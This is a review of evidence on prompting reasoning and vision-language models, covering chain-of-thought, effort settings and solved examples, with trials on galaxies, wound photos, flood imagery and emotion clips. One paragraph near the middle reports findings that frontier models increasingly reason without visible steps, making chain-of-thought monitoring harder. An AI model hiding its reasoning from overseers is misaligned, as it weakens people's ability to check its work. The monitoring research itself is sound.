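Nori and colleagues point out that o1-preview could still use its hidden reasoning tokens when told to output only its answer. The same was probably true of o3 with KidGym's direct prompt.

The amount of hidden reasoning did depend on the prompt. Two prompts asked for only the answer, but one said that the user was in an emergency and needed it as fast as possible, while the other told the model to take as much time as it needed. The unhurried prompt produced many more reasoning tokens, and accuracy tended to be higher. Part of the difference may be because the rushed prompt made the model stop too soon.

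An instruction about reasoning can therefore change how much a model reasons, even if the model would have reasoned without it. This may have happened with o3 in KidGym's mazes.

Jin and colleagues give one example with images. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking had to choose which of several geological maps showed overlapping regions like those in a sample map. It answered wrongly with the direct prompt and correctly with the chain-of-thought prompt. A single example can't show that the prompt caused the improvement, particularly since the models' replies were partly random.

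A prompt also controls the format of the answer and whether the user gets an explanation. When the reasoning is hidden, an explanation shows the user some working, but they can't compare it with the reasoning the model did before answering.

Some models have an effort setting, which controls reasoning more directly than words in a prompt. McCarty and Morales (2025), in *Artificial Phantasia*, tested GPT-5 at four settings on puzzles about imagined pictures. In one, the model has to imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left and attach a J to the bottom. The result looks like an umbrella. The average score out of 5 rose with each setting:

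| GPT-5's effort setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Minimal | 2.04 |
| Low | 2.53 |
| Medium | 2.97 |
| High | 3.35 |

The 100 people who took the test averaged 2.85. The difference between GPT-5's medium and high effort settings could be due to chance, but high was clearly better than low or minimal.

These puzzles contained no pictures, so the results measure spatial reasoning in words rather than the ability to read an image. In a second version of the test, o3 had an image generator draw each step and then used the drawings, and its average fell from 3.13 to 2.77. McCarty and Morales note that image generators are poor at combining shapes as instructed, so the drawings may have misled the model.

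### Reasoning models compared with their base models

Jin and colleagues also compared six reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, using the same 12 kinds of task as in their prompting test. Five were open: two sizes of VL-Rethinker, two of MM-Eureka, and QVQ-72B-Preview. The sixth was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking.

On average, the open reasoning models were only slightly better than their base models. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking gained substantially across the reasoning tasks and improved by 24.7 points on algorithmic puzzles. A gain that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though each task had only a few hundred questions. With 200 puzzles, the standard error would be 5 points even if half of the answers changed between right and wrong.

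Algorithmic puzzles suit long reasoning because they often require a model to keep track of a changing situation. In one puzzle, a rotten kiwi in a grid spoils the fresh ones next to it every minute, and the model must work out how long it will take until no fresh ones are left. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its thinking mode, listed the contents of the grid, updated the list for each minute and correctly answered that it would take two minutes. Once the model has read the grid, it can do the rest in text.

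Jin and colleagues suggest that the open models gained little because their developers trained them mainly on mathematics. This is plausible, but the comparison can't confirm it, because Gemini's developer may have used more data, more computation or a different method. The paper includes no experiment that varies only the training data.

The description of this comparison doesn't specify which prompt the base models received. If they also wrote out their reasoning, the comparison measures only what the special training added to ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, but if they answered directly, it measures the effect of reasoning as well.

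### Two versions of Qwen3-VL

The Qwen Team tested its Instruct (non-thinking) and Thinking models at six sizes. For four of those sizes, the next table shows the Thinking model's score minus the Instruct model's, in percentage points. OCRBench is normally scored out of 1,000, so its differences are divided by ten. ODinW-13 measures detection quality instead of accuracy.

| Benchmark | Task | 2B | 8B | 32B | 235B |
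|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | Competition mathematics with diagrams | +14.3 | +8.8 | +6.8 | +8.1 |
| MUIRBench | Questions about several images | +20.7 | +12.4 | +7.5 | +7.1 |
| MMMU | College-level subjects | +8.0 | +4.5 | +2.1 | +1.9 |
| CountBench | Counting objects | −4.3 | +11.0 | −0.8 | +0.7 |
| RefCOCO | Locating a described object | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| VSI-Bench | Spatial questions about videos | −5.9 | −2.8 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
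| OCRBench | Reading text in images | −6.6 | −7.7 | −4.0 | −4.5 |
| ODinW-13 | Finding all objects of given kinds | −7.4 | −4.9 | −4.8 | −5.4 |

At all six sizes, the Thinking model did better on MathVision and MUIRBench and worse on OCRBench and ODinW-13. This resembles Jin and colleagues' results for prompts, where written reasoning helped with mathematics and tasks with several images. The 8B Thinking model's large gain on CountBench probably reflects a poor baseline, because the 8B Instruct model scored 80.5%, well below the 2B model's 88.4%.

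These differences don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the developers trained the two versions on different data. The Thinking models may read text less well because their training put less weight on that skill, rather than because they reason first. The Instruct models also reason in some replies. The largest one almost certainly wrote out its working on AIME 2025, where it solved 74.7% of the problems, in text, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per reply.

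The ability to examine parts of an image can also matter. On V*, a test of small details in large images, the 8B Thinking model scored 77.5% without tools and the Instruct model scored 90.1% with them. The Qwen Team estimates that tools add about 5 points on this benchmark, so the Instruct model would probably have outscored the Thinking model even without them.

Results conflict on the effect of size. *WildTableBench* (2026), which tests models on questions about images of tables, found the opposite of the trend in the mathematics scores above.

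| Qwen3-VL size | Instruct | Thinking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 5.8% | 4.1% | −1.7 |
| 4B | 7.9% | 7.7% | −0.2 |
| 8B | 9.9% | 14.7% | +4.8 |
| 235B | 25.2% | 34.7% | +9.5 |

The paper infers that explicit reasoning is more useful in larger models. It also describes the Thinking model's advantage at 2B as small, but that model scored lower than the Instruct one. Difficulty may better explain the conflict. The 2B models get about one table question in 20 right, so they probably can't read the tables well enough for reasoning to help. On MMMU, the largest Instruct model already scores 78.7%, which leaves less room for reasoning to improve the score. Gains seem to be greatest when a model can extract the information it needs from an image but can't yet draw the right conclusion from it.

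### Switching reasoning on and off in one model

Testing one model at different reasoning settings avoids the problem of different training. The Qwen Team did this with three commercial models used for comparison. It ran Gemini 2.5 Pro with normal thinking and with a 128-token thinking budget, GPT-5 at high and minimal effort, and Claude Opus 4.1 with thinking on and off. In each cell below, the score with little or no thinking comes first.

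| Benchmark | Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | Mathematics with diagrams | 65.9 → 82.9 | 43.0 → 84.1 | 68.1 → 70.6 |
| LogicVista | Visual logic | 68.7 → 72.0 | 46.3 → 71.8 | 63.5 → 67.3 |
| VLMs Are Blind | Simple judgments about lines and shapes | 78.5 → 86.1 | 53.4 → 80.5 | 72.2 → 77.8 |
| EmbSpatialBench | Spatial relations | 73.3 → 79.1 | 75.1 → 82.9 | 66.0 → 69.2 |
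| CountBench | Counting objects | 91.0 → 91.0 | 87.8 → 91.7 | 91.9 → 93.1 |
| SimpleVQA | Factual questions about images | 66.9 → 65.4 | 56.7 → 61.8 | 55.7 → 56.7 |
| DocVQA | Reading documents | 94.0 → 92.6 | 89.6 → 91.5 | 89.2 → 92.5 |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images | 87.2 → 86.6 | 78.7 → 81.0 | 75.0 → 76.4 |

On MathVerse, more reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 41.1 points, Gemini's by 17.0 and Claude's by only 2.5. GPT-5 and Gemini reached almost the same score, so most of the difference between their gains comes from their baselines. GPT-5 at minimal effort may have given short answers, while Claude with thinking off could still write its working in the visible reply, but the Qwen Team doesn't report reply lengths. None of these settings forces a model to answer without working, so the gains may understate what reasoning contributes.

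The results also suggest that reasoning doesn't necessarily harm perception. VLMs Are Blind mostly tests whether a model can see simple shapes correctly, and GPT-5, Claude and Gemini all did better on it with more reasoning. On OCRBench, GPT-5 and Claude improved slightly and Gemini barely changed, whereas Qwen's Thinking models lost 4 to 8 points. Qwen's losses may therefore come partly from how its models were trained, although different model families could also respond differently to the same setting.

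Some scores in this comparison probably depend on answer format. On the chart benchmark ChartQA, GPT-5 scored below 60% at both settings, while the tiny Qwen3-VL-2B Instruct scored 79.1%. With more thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 20.7 points, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 8.4. ChartQA is fairly easy, so such large changes in opposite directions are more likely to reflect how the models wrote their answers than how well they read charts. A few other scores, including Gemini's CountBench score with thinking on, come from developers' own reports, so the conditions may not match exactly.

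Switching reasoning off may have less effect as models improve. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining.

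### Solved examples can still help

Adding five examples to the prompt clearly lowered o1-preview's accuracy on MedQA in tests that Nori and colleagues ran three times to allow for randomness. Across all their medical benchmarks, examples had inconsistent effects and slightly lowered accuracy on average. The researchers suggest that several similar examples may have confused the model. A more detailed description of the task helped a little, and a majority vote over several runs helped on every benchmark.

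DeepSeek-AI is more definite. It writes that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades" R1's performance, but gives no figures or list of tasks to support this.

At least one later result contradicts it. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model's accuracy at rating Amazon reviews on a five-level scale rose from 76.77% with no examples to 91.29% with 30. Examples may help here because a reviewer's choice between four and five stars depends on how people use the scale, which a model can't work out by reasoning alone. The examples supply that information, much as they define the made-up words in VL-ICL Bench. A MedQA question is already clear, so examples have less to add.

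Earlier problems don't always distract a reasoning model. McCarty and Morales tested o3 and o3-Pro on their imagery puzzles both in separate conversations and in a single one that kept the previous puzzles in context. The scores were nearly the same. But this isn't a full test of in-context prompting, because the earlier puzzles came with the model's own answers rather than solutions known to be correct.

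All of these tests used text, so KidGym, whose examples included images, is more relevant to vision-language models. With those examples, o3 improved on the mazes but got worse at Sorting. The evidence doesn't show that examples always harm reasoning models. Examples seem most useful when they contain information that the question leaves out, such as how to apply a rating scale.

### Advice from OpenAI and DeepSeek

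Nori and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI's guide for o1 advised against chain-of-thought prompts. OpenAI considered them unnecessary because the model already reasoned internally, and warned that they could sometimes make the results worse. It also cautioned that solved examples or extra retrieved documents might not help, and that too much added material could lower performance.

For R1, DeepSeek-AI recommends describing the problem directly, specifying the output format and leaving out examples. Its advice against examples is firmer than OpenAI's, but its recommendations don't mention step-by-step instructions.

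Both companies know their models well and have probably seen many more results than they publish, but neither backs its warning with a comparison of prompts that readers could check. Both warnings also concern early reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't accept images, so the advice for it doesn't show how to prompt a newer model about a photograph.

The advice against step-by-step instructions does not rule out instructions about effort. Nori and colleagues' unhurried prompt asked o1-preview to take more time and care without telling it how to solve the problem, and the model produced longer reasoning. This cost more because OpenAI charged the same price for hidden reasoning tokens as for visible output. DeepSeek-AI acknowledges that R1 sometimes reasons too much about simple questions, so users may do better to ask for less reasoning on easy visual tasks.

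## Trials in astronomy, medicine and disaster assessment

Images in astronomy, medicine and disaster assessment differ from those in general benchmarks, and each field has its own labelling rules. Trials in these fields mostly find that solved examples help, often much more than on ordinary visual questions. Chain-of-thought prompts usually make little difference or lower accuracy. One medical trial reports a large gain from them, but the two prompts it compared differed in more than the instruction to reason.

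The evidence from these trials is less reliable than that from the benchmark studies, because the test sets are often small and some researchers chose their best prompts using the same questions they report results on.

### Radio galaxies and the majority label

Drozdova, Kinakh and colleagues (2025), in *Radio Astronomy in the Era of Vision-Language Models*, had models sort radio images of galaxies into two types. An FR-I galaxy is brightest near its center, and its jets fade outward. An FR-II galaxy is brightest at its outer edges. The test set had 104 images, and the models received one of five kinds of help:

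- **Text:** a description of the two types.
- **Diagram:** the description and a schematic drawing.
- **Fixed images:** four labeled images, the same ones for every question.
- **Nearest neighbors:** the five labeled images most similar to the test image, according to CLIP.
- **Balanced neighbors:** similar labeled images, with equal numbers of each type.

The researchers wrote 12 versions of the text prompt and eight of each other kind of prompt. Some versions asked for a direct answer and others asked for reasoning. The table shows accuracy, calculated from the error rates, for prompts that placed the test image after the question.

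| Help | Gemini 2.5 Flash: worst | Median | Best | Qwen2-VL-7B: worst | Median | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 66% | 72% | 87% | 47% | 58% | 66% |
| Diagram | 67% | 80% | 84% | 54% | 61% | 71% |
| Fixed images | 48% | 80% | 84% | 63% | 76% | 81% |
| Nearest neighbors | 65% | 79% | 90% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| Balanced neighbors | 32% | 77% | 88% | 44% | 62% | 68% |

Example images clearly helped Qwen. For Gemini, a diagram did about as well as labeled images, judging by the medians.

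The best scores overstate the models' accuracy. At 80% accuracy on 104 images, the standard error is about 4 points. If eight prompt wordings were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still beat the average by about 1.4 standard errors, or nearly 6 points. The actual effect of luck is smaller because every wording was tested on the same images, but a user who picks one sensible wording should expect a score closer to the median.

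Balancing the neighbors tests whether a model merely follows the majority label. A simple vote among the ordinary neighbors scored about 79%, but when the neighbors include equal numbers of each type, there is no majority to follow.

Qwen2-VL-7B's median fell from 76% to 62% when the neighbors were balanced, about what it scored with a diagram, while Gemini's hardly changed. Qwen's drop fits the majority-vote behavior that Bertini Baldassini and colleagues found in image classification. But the majority label is real evidence about the galaxy, so a model that sensibly combined it with the image would also lose accuracy without it. The effect of balancing also depended on the prompt's wording, as Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed above 70% with two of the direct prompts but fell from 71% to 48% with a third.

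Asking for reasoning lowered average accuracy. With nearest neighbors, Gemini averaged 83% over the four direct prompts and 73% over the four reasoning prompts, and Qwen2-VL-7B averaged 79% and 75%. Part of Gemini's loss came from a scoring error, because the software took the last galaxy type mentioned in a reply as the answer, and Gemini sometimes answered correctly and then added that the galaxy was not the other type. With one reasoning prompt and the test image placed first, its measured accuracy was 19%, far below what guessing would give.

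Gemini got its best text-only result from a reasoning prompt that had it list the visible features, analyze them and estimate the probability of each type. Its best score with balanced neighbors also came from a reasoning prompt. The researchers didn't test these wordings on new galaxies, so the advantage may not hold for them.

Drozdova and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-VL-7B on all 729 labeled training images, and it scored 97%, which no prompt came close to matching. When they fine-tuned it on only 36 images, it scored 76%, no better than the same model with a typical nearest-neighbor prompt.

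### Wound photographs and a closer test for copying

A follow-up medical study checks for vote-following image by image. Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models*, tested 11 open models small enough to run on a laptop, so that a clinic wouldn't have to send patients' photographs elsewhere. They switched off reasoning mode and told the models to reply with only a label. The main test used 250 photographs in ten categories, such as burns and pressure wounds.

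The prompts contained no examples, ten random examples or the ten nearest neighbors. A similarity-weighted vote among the same neighbors scored 70.8%. In the last two columns, "kept" is the model's accuracy on cases the vote got right, and "rescued" is its accuracy on cases the vote got wrong.

| Model | No examples | Random | Neighbors | Kept | Rescued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 64.8% | 65.2% | 86.8% | 96.6% | 63.0% |
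| Qwen3.5-27B | 58.0% | 63.6% | 86.0% | 96.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 31.6% | 45.6% | 78.0% | 92.1% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 28.0% | 32.4% | 70.4% | 85.3% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 12.8% | 19.6% | 32.8% | 36.2% | 24.7% |

A model's accuracy combines the last two columns:

accuracy = vote accuracy × share kept + (1 − vote accuracy) × share rescued

For Qwen3.5-27B, this is 0.708 × 0.960 + 0.292 × 0.616 = 0.860. A model that only followed the vote would keep all of the vote's correct answers and rescue none of its wrong ones. Qwen3.5-2B scored almost the same as the vote but was right about partly different photographs, so it wasn't just following the vote.

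The rescues don't prove that a model learned from comparing the images. Qwen3.5-27B got 58.0% right with no examples, so it may have recognized many of the rescued wounds without them. Its zero-shot accuracy on the photographs the vote got wrong would help separate the two explanations.

Results on a second, harder set of 90 photographs followed the same pattern. Qwen3.5-27B scored 36.7% with no examples and 63.3% with neighbors, while the vote scored 46.7%. The researchers split both sets at random. If two photographs of the same wound ended up on opposite sides of the split, the nearest neighbor would reveal the correct answer, an advantage a clinic wouldn't have with a new patient.

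### Ten well-chosen examples or hundreds of random ones

Most of the gains on wounds leveled off at eight to ten neighbors. Models seem to need far more examples when those are chosen at random. In *Many-Shot In-Context Learning in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Jiang, Irvin and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro up to almost 2,000 examples on 14 datasets, most of them medical scans, satellite pictures or other specialized images. The table compares accuracy with no examples to accuracy with the number of examples that worked best.

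| Task | Categories | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease in photographs | 7 | 34.9% → 53.6% | 33.3% → 56.5% |
| Eye disease in retinal images | 4 | 31.7% → 37.5% | 25.8% → 55.0% |
| Tumors in tissue images | 2 | 77.0% → 90.0% | 71.0% → 83.0% |
| Land use in satellite images | 10 | 55.4% → 84.2% | 36.2% → 74.2% |
| Drug binding from drawings of molecules | 2 | 50.0% → 55.0% | 48.0% → 55.5% |

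Over the ten classification datasets, both models gained an average of 17 points. On the eye images, Gemini's accuracy rose by only about 2 points with the first 20 examples, then by another 27 as more were added. GPT-4o was less steady, and on many datasets its accuracy dropped sharply with the first examples and recovered only with many more. Testing it with just a few would have made examples look harmful.

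Jiang and colleagues chose the number of examples that scored best on the test images, which inflates the gains a little. They did not compare their results with a neighbor vote, and the examples may have helped in ways other than supplying labels. When the researchers put up to 50 unanswered test questions into one prompt with no examples, Gemini's accuracy rose substantially on three datasets. They attribute this partly to the model seeing more images of the kind it had to classify.

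Parts of this study soon became outdated. Its two open models, Llama 3.2-Vision and InternLM-XComposer2.5, gained nothing from examples, but two years later, open models small enough for a laptop gained 20 points or more from them in tests on wounds.

Examples carefully chosen by experts don't always help. For *SMMILE*, Rabow, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 11 medical experts write 111 problems, each with at least two examples designed to demonstrate the task. Another language model judged the answers. Across 15 models, examples raised the score by 8 points on average. GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.9%, but LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, fell from 21.7% to 10.2%. Picking an answer at random from the examples would have scored 27.9%, and seven of the models scored lower than that even when given the examples.

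The measured effect of examples depended on whether the judge or human experts scored the replies. With examples, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 1 point in the judge's scores but gained 5 in the experts'. Llama-3.2-Vision-90B gained 9 points in the judge's scores but lost almost 4 in the experts'. Rabow and colleagues suspect that the judge scored replies too highly when they imitated the wording of the examples. They also found that a single irrelevant example could lower performance, and that models did better when the most relevant example came last.

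### Medical questions with and without chain-of-thought

A medical trial published in 2025 tested the same models with and without chain-of-thought prompting on PMC-VQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about figures from medical papers. It reported that the prompting greatly improved accuracy, from 54.7% to 72.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 52.7% to 69.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 48.0% to 67.3% for GPT-4o mini.

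The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, though, because the chain-of-thought prompts also gave much fuller guidance on how to read a medical image. They averaged about 600 tokens, while the direct prompts averaged 250 to 270. The researchers revised the prompts with advice from medical experts and reported only those that worked best. They describe a sample of 100 questions per model, but Gemini's printed score of 54.667% is impossible with 100 questions. The printed scores fit about 300 answers per model. Gains of 16 to 19 points are too large to be chance with either sample size, but we can't tell how much came from reasoning and how much from better instructions.

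With short prompts, the effect reverses. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, told seven models either to answer in "a single word or phrase" or to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. These are the averages over five medical benchmarks, including PMC-VQA:

| Model | Direct | Chain-of-thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.4% | 62.1% | −14.3 |
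| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.4% | 61.9% | −8.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% | −5.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.5% | 46.2% | −4.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% | −3.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58.4% | 57.0% | −1.4 |

Chain-of-thought prompting lowered accuracy in 34 of 35 combinations of model and benchmark. On PMC-VQA, GPT-4o mini fell from 36.8% to 31.2%, although it had gained 19 points on that dataset in the earlier trial. The most obvious difference between the two trials is the guidance in the longer prompts. More specific instructions also helped Gemini 3 Pro on VSI-Bench.

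Wu and colleagues attribute the errors to perception, arguing that the model describes a subtle scan wrongly and then reasons from that description, much as Zhang found with spatial questions. They tested this on SLAKE, one of the five benchmarks, by adding a box around the relevant region and a description written by an expert-level model. Qwen3-VL-8B's chain-of-thought accuracy rose from 66.2% to 84.5%, and its direct accuracy from 71.9% to 84.4%.

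The help removed the loss for Qwen and for two of the three other models tested this way. In all three, chain-of-thought only matched direct answering, with scores within about 0.2 points of each other. A good description may also contain the answer, leaving the model little to work out under either prompt. Format may explain some of the original loss too, because several of the benchmarks include open-ended questions and only the direct prompt told the model to keep its answer short. That could matter most for Hulu-Med, whose accuracy on SLAKE dropped by 24 points.

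Built-in reasoning doesn't necessarily help with unusual scans either. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) paired 100 images of rare anatomy, such as two kidneys fused into one, with 100 images of ordinary anatomy. GPT-5 correctly answered 79.9% of the questions about ordinary images and 43.9% of those about rare ones. Three medical students averaged 91.2% and 83.0%.

Adjusting the reasoning effort of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet changed their accuracy on the rare images by only 1 to 4 points. Warning models that the anatomy might be unusual raised most models' accuracy by 4 to 14 points. Prompts with examples didn't close the gap, a less encouraging result than Wang and colleagues got with altered everyday pictures.

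### Flood damage seen from a drone

In applied work, examples are useful partly because they show the model labelling rules that the question leaves out. Zarbaft, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Instruct-ICL*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on drone images taken in Texas after Hurricane Harvey. One image shows plenty of water, but the dataset labels it "non-flooded" because the water hasn't reached houses or roads. A model can't know this convention from the question alone, so it needs examples to learn it.

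The method calls the model twice. In the first call, the model sees the question without the image and writes step-by-step instructions for answering it. In the second, it receives the instructions and the image and gives the answer. The researchers added solved examples to the first call, the second or both. For most questions, they used one similar image for each possible answer. Like the balanced neighbors in astronomy, this keeps the model from choosing an answer by counting labels.

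| Question | Zero-shot | Examples in first call | Examples in second call | Examples in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition of the whole scene | 90.8% | 95.6% | 88.1% | 90.6% |
| Condition of buildings | 83.5% | 92.6% | 83.0% | 88.1% |
| Condition of roads | 89.2% | 92.8% | 89.6% | 92.8% |
| Need for rescue | 91.5% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 92.1% |
| Density of housing | 39.2% | 43.8% | 42.6% | 50.0% |
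| Number of buildings | 26.7% | 31.8% | 25.6% | 31.8% |
| Number of flooded or unflooded buildings | 24.1% | 28.8% | 28.8% | 27.8% |

Examples worked best in the first call, where they improved results on all seven kinds of question. With examples in the second call, three kinds scored slightly below zero-shot. Zarbaft and colleagues explain that instructions written without examples were too generic. For the image with harmless water, those instructions included checking whether water had spread beyond its natural bounds, but not whether it had reached any houses.

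This design compares different placements of the examples, but it can't separate the effect of examples from that of reasoning instructions, because every version except zero-shot has both. Two more runs, one with only the instructions and one with only the examples, would show what each contributes. The published percentages are consistent with 176 questions about buildings, so the 9-point gain there amounts to 16 more correct answers. Several of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Counting scores stayed poor with every prompt, which matters if rescuers want to know how many houses are under water.

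### Emotions in video clips

Han, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Pioneering Multimodal Emotion Recognition in the Era of Large Models*, compared prompts for naming the emotions in a clip without a fixed list of answers. The 332 clips came mostly from Chinese films and television. The researchers grouped synonyms, then scored the answers by the harmonic mean of precision (the share of named emotions that were right) and recall (the share of the right emotions that were named).

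One model described the video and another the sound. A text-only language model then read both descriptions and the subtitles and named the emotions. The researchers varied only this last model's prompt. These are the averages over seven language models:

| Prompt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain task description | 66.8 |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 66.9 |
| Handwritten instructions | 66.7 |
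| Handwritten instructions and one invented example | 68.1 |
| Several imaginary experts | 65.7 |

The paper reports that scores generally improve from the plain prompt to step-by-step reasoning to handwritten instructions, but the three averages are practically the same. Only the example helped, and even that small gain is slightly uncertain, because Qwen2.5-7B has identical precision, recall and overall scores with the plain prompt and with the example, which looks like a copying mistake.

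Reasoning models gained little overall. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.6, against 66.4 for DeepSeek-V3, the related ordinary model. Its precision was higher (64.4% against 59.9%) and its recall lower (68.9% against 74.6%), so a larger share of the emotions it named were right, but it missed more of those in the clip. Han and colleagues suggest that long reasoning is excessive for clips that last four seconds on average. The language model never saw the clips, so none of these prompts could recover a facial expression missed at an earlier stage.
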